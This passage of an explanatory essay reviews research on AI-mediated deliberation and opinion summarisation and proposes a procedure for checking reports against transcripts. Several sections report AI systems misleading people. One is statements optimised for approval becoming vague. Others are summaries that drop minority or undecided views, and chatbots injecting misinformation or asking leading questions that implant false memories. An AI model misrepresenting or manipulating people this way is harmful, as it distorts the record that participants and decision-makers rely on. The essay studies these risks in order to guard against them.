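2. **Candidate statements.** A language model reads all the opinions and writes many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. **Predicted rankings.** A second model estimates how much each person would agree with each candidate, given that person's opinion. The system turns these estimates into one ranking per person.
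4. **Simulated election.** A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best candidates. The participants then rank these themselves, and the winner goes back to the group.
5. **Critiques and revision.** Each person writes what is wrong with the winning statement. The system drafts new candidates using the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner, and the group ranks them again.
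6. **Final choice.** The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares candidates in pairs. A candidate that beats every other one head to head wins. If none does, the method compares chains of victories. For example, it could be used on Mill Street with Carla, who thinks the closure made the street safer, Dev, whose bus it delayed, and Ellen, a new resident who likes the closure. The candidates are "extend the closure", "end the closure" and "count first", the draft about the traffic count and the survey.

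| Resident | Predicted first choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | End | Count first | Extend |
| Dev | End | Count first | Extend |
| Carla | Extend | Count first | End |
| Ellen | Extend | Count first | End |
| Ben | Count first | Extend | End |

"Count first" has the fewest first choices, but it beats both "extend" and "end" by three to two. Ana, Dev and Ben prefer it to "extend", and Carla, Ellen and Ben prefer it to "end". Four of the five residents rank it second and none of them proposed it, so it is a sensible compromise but a poor description of what the residents think.

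The predicted rankings need care too. "Dev would put ending the closure first" is a guess, and publishing it as Dev's view would attribute to him a preference he may not have. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predictions so that they can correct them, and having the system ask clarifying questions when it is unsure. They also warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble explaining what they want. A model with more general ability isn't necessarily more accurate. In the 2024 experiments, a fairly small, dated model trained on people's rankings predicted them better than a large general-purpose model did.

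According to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, the system generates statements "with the goal of maximizing group approval ratings". This could make its output less accurate as a record, because the system could produce a vaguer statement that everybody likes instead of one that records a disagreement exactly. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in small groups, but they worry that the same goal could produce short, bland statements in very large groups.

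### What the experiments found

The 5,734 participants in the experiments showed a modest preference for the AI's statements over those written by human mediators, and rated the AI's as more informative, clearer and less biased. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the AI's statement in 56% of cases. The human mediators were people playing that role for the experiment, so the result is only weak evidence of how the system would compare with an experienced professional.

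Groups were also less divided after AI mediation, while unmediated discussion didn't reduce disagreement. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the work with a demographically representative sample of people in the UK. By removing parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity.

These are good tests of a mediator, but they don't show whether a statement correctly describes what anyone said, and the researchers didn't intend them to. Even if a group enthusiastically approved the sentence about surveying the shops, a report that Ana had called for a survey would still be false.

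The result on majority and minority views is closer to a test of reporting. The researchers used text embeddings, which represent a passage's meaning as a list of numbers, to estimate how much each side's opinions influenced the group statement. Before the critiques, each side's influence was roughly proportional to its size. After the critiques, the minority's influence tended to exceed its share of the group.

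One possible reason is that people who dislike the first draft have more to say about it. This may help produce a compromise, since people who already agree don't need persuading. But it is a problem if a council reads the statement as a measure of opinion. Suppose four residents want to extend the closure and only Dev opposes it. If half of the revised statement deals with bus delays after his critique, the council might conclude that the residents were evenly split. Printing the number of residents on each side beside the statement would prevent this.

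The Harvard summary instead reports that the AI's statements presented the majority position better than the human mediators' statements did, with no significant difference in how well they included the minority. This is compatible with the embedding result, because comparing the AI with human mediators can't show whether either gave each side its proportionate share.

### Objections, and a risk at larger scale

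*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* is the fullest assessment of the Habermas Machine, but several of its authors built the system, so the assessment isn't independent. The paper acknowledges that people might exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement towards them, and that nobody knows how participants would behave if a real political decision depended on the result.

*Computation and Deliberation*, an outside critique in Communications of the ACM, accepts that the findings are statistically sound but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues concede that the process may do little to build trust or empathy, because participants never talk to each other directly. They reply that privacy frees people from social pressure, that it is an open question whether personal contact is needed to reach a good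 proposal, and that small face-to-face meetings exclude most of the people a decision affects. In surveys after the experiments, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

The lack of contact between participants also affects accuracy. In a meeting, Ben can interrupt when somebody misdescribes his position, but in private mediation Carla may know his position only from the group statement, and Ben can't tell how she has understood it.

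To include more people, Tessler and colleagues propose working in layers. A thousand residents would split into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would make the process easier to check than a single summary of a thousand opinions. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that with so many, it is already hard to tell whether a statement relies on invented opinions.

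Summarising discussions in layers could make the model's suggestions look like public opinion. If the model proposes a survey at one table and the residents there accept it, the next level receives "we want a survey" in the same form as a view that residents brought with them. After two more rounds, the final statement may say that a thousand residents want a survey, although the idea came from the model. The model's notes should therefore record, at each level, whether a participant or the model first made each claim and how many people endorsed that wording.

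### Summarising thousands of opinions

Polis, an older online tool for public consultation, avoids some of these problems by having participants vote on short statements submitted by other participants. The software groups people with similar voting patterns and highlights where they agree or split. This leaves a good record of what people committed to, because each vote applies to an exact sentence, but it captures less of their reasons.

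Language models can put those results into prose. Christopher Small and colleagues examined the opportunities and risks of doing this with Polis in 2023, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* cites their paper for the risk that summaries favour majority views. Models can also misreport opinion by merging statements. Suppose all residents vote on two statements, and 70% agree that the council should restart the traffic count while 40% agree that it should publish its old traffic data. A model might write that most residents want the council to restart the count and publish the data, but at most 40% agreed with both statements.

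Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, see summarising as a way for AI to help people deliberate without making judgments for them. They acknowledge that preserving minority views in summaries is hard. But deciding that two comments make the same point is itself a judgment about what their writers meant, and it affects what readers of the summary learn.

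*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* tests such summaries on a large scale. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, is based on ten questions. Five ask people to take a side, for example on whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five are open-ended, such as "How has AI changed your life?" For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000.

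Five models then wrote 750 summaries from groups of opinions of various sizes. The researchers recruited another 4,500 people, six for each summary. Each of them wrote an opinion on the question, rated the summary from 1 to 5 and compared it with a second summary. They judged four things:

- **Representativeness:** how far the summary reflects the person's own perspective.
- **Informativeness:** how much useful information it gives.
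- **Neutrality:** whether it presents a balanced view.
- **Policy approval:** whether the person would approve of policymakers using it.

Representativeness measures whether a summary captures a person's view, which a summary can do without getting any assertion right. If Ana opposes extending the closure but only asked a question, she might still give the highest rating to "Ana said that she opposes extending the closure".

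The people who rated the summaries had also not written any of the opinions in them. A rater could give a low score to a perfect summary of ten opinions because they disagreed with all ten, or a high score to a summary containing an invented argument because they happened to believe it. The ratings help show whether members of the public see their outlook in a summary, but they don't test whether it reports its sources correctly.

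### Can a model do the judging?

The researchers gave general-purpose language models the same opinions, summaries and instructions as people. The models' scores correlated only weakly with people's. On a scale where 0 is no correlation and 1 is perfect correlation, the better results for representativeness and policy approval were around 0.30 to 0.35, and none on any measure exceeded 0.4.

This result counts against replacing a public panel with a chatbot, but it doesn't show that the models misread the summaries. Only one person judged each combination of opinion and summary, so we can't tell from the study how closely two people with the same opinion would have agreed. Some of the gap may come from people using the rating scale differently, with one giving a 3 where another would give a 4.

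The researchers also trained their own judge, DeliberationJudge, by fine-tuning a small language model on 3,600 of the human judgments. On the other 900, its average correlation with people was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the next best judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its correlation with people's ratings of representativeness was 0.50, so its scores account for about a quarter of the variation in those ratings. DeliberationJudge took about 0.03 seconds per item, while most of the general-purpose models took more than 8.

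The researchers then used DeliberationJudge to compare 18 models as summarisers. GPT-5 Mini came first with an average of 0.622 and Qwen3 0.6B came last with 0.550. The researchers had converted the ratings to a range from 0 to 1, where a score *s* corresponds to roughly 8*s* − 1 points on the original scale, so the best model got about 4.0 out of 5 and the worst about 3.4.

DeliberationJudge's scores aren't a sound basis for choosing between the leading models. Its ranking of the five models that wrote the original summaries, judged on representativeness, had a correlation of 0.60 with people's ranking. With only five models, a random order would do at least that well about one time in six.

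Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. An opinion's position in the list made no consistent difference for the two models the researchers checked, unlike speaking order in parliamentary debates.

### Which opinions went missing

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and the other about how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minority opinions in two ways: by asking people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and by using software to find opinions whose content was unusual compared with others on the same side or theme. The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored on representativeness, with the approximate difference on the five-point scale in brackets.

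| How the researchers identified the minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People said that their view was unusual | Up to 0.08 (0.6 points) | About 0.02 (0.2 points) |
| Software found the content unusual | 0.03 (0.2 points) | 0.04 (0.3 points) |

Across all ten original questions, the software's method gave an average gap of 0.036. Randomly chosen groups of the same size had a gap of only 0.001, so group size doesn't explain the result. The differences are small, but they are in the same direction for nearly every model.

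The two methods picked out mostly different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. The software flagged someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha, and someone who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. One of the people who considered themselves a minority wasn't sure whether the tariffs would help or hurt and wanted more data.

It seems reasonable for a summary of a thousand answers to leave out the kombucha, but leaving out the person who wasn't sure is more serious if many people gave similar answers, because sorting everyone into supporters and opponents then misstates what they think. The researchers suggest that hesitant answers are easier for a model to overlook. A tester can check this by listing "undecided" as a position in the answer key and counting how often the summaries include it.

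DeliberationJudge may also score unusual opinions lower even when the summary includes them. It was trained on ordinary opinions, and the comparison with random groups wouldn't reveal such a bias because those groups also contain mostly ordinary opinions. One could test this by adding a clear sentence about each unusual opinion to a summary by hand and checking whether that opinion's score rises as much as a common opinion's does after the same change.

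### Asking participants to check the report

Participants can settle some things that nobody else can. For example, only Ana knows whether her question about the whole town was sincere. But if she gets a model's report with the question "Are you happy with this?", her answer could be about what she said, what she meant at the time or what she thinks now.

In an experiment on conspiracy beliefs in *Just the Facts* (2026), a model restates a participant's belief in one sentence that the person "would concur with". The instructions tell the model not to mention that it is a belief and to "frame it as an assertion". The participant then rates how strongly they believe the sentence.

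Unhedged statements work for measuring belief because participants can express doubt through their ratings. Someone who wrote "I sometimes wonder whether the council faked the count" might give "The council faked the traffic count" a low rating. But if that sentence appeared in a report without the rating, it would turn their suspicion into an accusation. Participants' approval doesn't guarantee that a sentence is faithful either, since they may approve one that is close to their view but firmer than anything they said.

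Reading an inaccurate report may also change what people remember. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026), 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same researchers say that errors in such reports can distort people's memory and perceptions of the incident. Actively reviewing the report gave partial protection.

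Other evidence suggests the form of the check matters. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than those who didn't, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The effect was largest among people who talked with a misleading chatbot. Giving Ana a document to mark up is therefore probably safer than having a chatbot interview her about it.

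If an interview is necessary, the wording of the questions matters because a leading question can change what someone remembers. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) gives the example of a witness who sees a crime involving a knife. An AI interviewer asks about a gun, and the witness later remembers one. Asking Ben "Why did you accuse the council of hiding data?" would similarly suggest an answer, while "What did you say about the traffic count?" would not.

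People may not notice that a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews and said they trusted the reviews more. But the summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as such. So Ben's claim that he ignored the model's summary when he described his position is weak evidence that he did.

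Help with writing can also make it unclear who wrote what. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) had 184 people develop ideas both alone and with a chatbot, and a week later asked them which were which. Users "misremember what they created with AI or without", according to the paper's subtitle. If a model helps Ana polish her opinion before a consultation, somebody should keep her original, because she may not be able to say later which words were hers.

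None of these experiments had people check a report of their own side of a dispute. People may remember their own arguments better than the details of a stranger's case. They may also prefer to remember that they were consistent or right. The evidence is strong enough to justify a few easy precautions, but it doesn't show how often a wrong report would change what Ana remembers saying.

### A checking procedure

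The following steps use participants' knowledge while keeping the original record intact.

1. **Record positions first.** Before anyone sees the model's output, save the transcript and ask each participant to write down what they think and how sure they are. Make the answer key at this stage too.

2. **Keep reports and drafts apart.** Give the report and the proposed joint statement separate headings, or separate documents. In the statement, mark every claim that no participant made, such as the survey of the shops.

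3. **Show each claim beside its source.** Put "Ben said that he had seen no evidence that the closure caused the loss" next to his own sentence. If a claim rests on several passages, show them all, and include the question that the speaker was answering. This lets Ben check the report against the transcript instead of against his memory.

4. **Label implied content.** "Ana's question suggested that she was against extending the closure" should carry the label "implied" and the reason given in the answer key.

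5. **Ask separate questions.** For each claim, ask "Does this match what you said?", then "Is this what you meant?", and finally "Is it still your view?"

6. **Log corrections.** Keep the original line, the participant's comment, the relevant passage and the decision. Someone other than the participant should make the decision.

Here is how a log for Mill Street might look:

| Line in the draft | Participant's comment | Transcript | Decision |
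|---|---|---|---|
| Ben accused the council of hiding data. | "I never said that." | He said only that the count stopped in March. | Delete the line. |
| Ana's question suggested that she was against extending the closure. | "I was only asking." | She asked the question and stated no view. | Report the question, and add her comment as a later clarification. |
| Ana said that some shops lost customers. | "I said most shops." | "Some shops" | Keep the line, and note that she now says "most". |
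| Ben said that he had seen no evidence that the closure caused the loss. | "I've seen some since." | The line matches his words. | Keep the line, and add his new view with its date. |

Only the comment about hiding data points to an outright error by the model. A tester who counted all four as errors would make the model look much worse than it was. Rewriting the lines to please the participants would lose the record of what they said.

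Some participants may be too busy to check their lines, and those who feel that nobody listened to them the first time may be the least likely to reply. Testers should report how many participants checked their lines, and should check the remaining lines against the answer key instead of treating them as approved.

For a joint statement, the log should show how many people endorsed the exact final wording and how many rejected it. Predicted votes don't count as endorsements. If an editor later changes "before it decides" to "before it extends the closure", the earlier votes no longer apply, because the new wording suggests that the council will extend the closure.

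A tester can find out whether the check catches errors by putting one deliberate error into the reports that 100 volunteers receive about their own discussion. Suppose half of the volunteers see each claim beside its source passage and the others see only the report. If 40 of the 50 with sources spot the error and only 25 of the 50 without them do, the passages are helping. The tester should also count how many correct lines each group wrongly changes, because people who are suspicious of everything would also catch more errors.

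To measure the effect on memory in this setting, the tester could ask the volunteers a week later what they had said in the discussion and compare their answers with the recording. A third group that received an accurate report would show how much people forget anyway. The volunteers would need to agree in advance to a study that might include inaccurate material, and the tester would have to show them the correct record afterwards.
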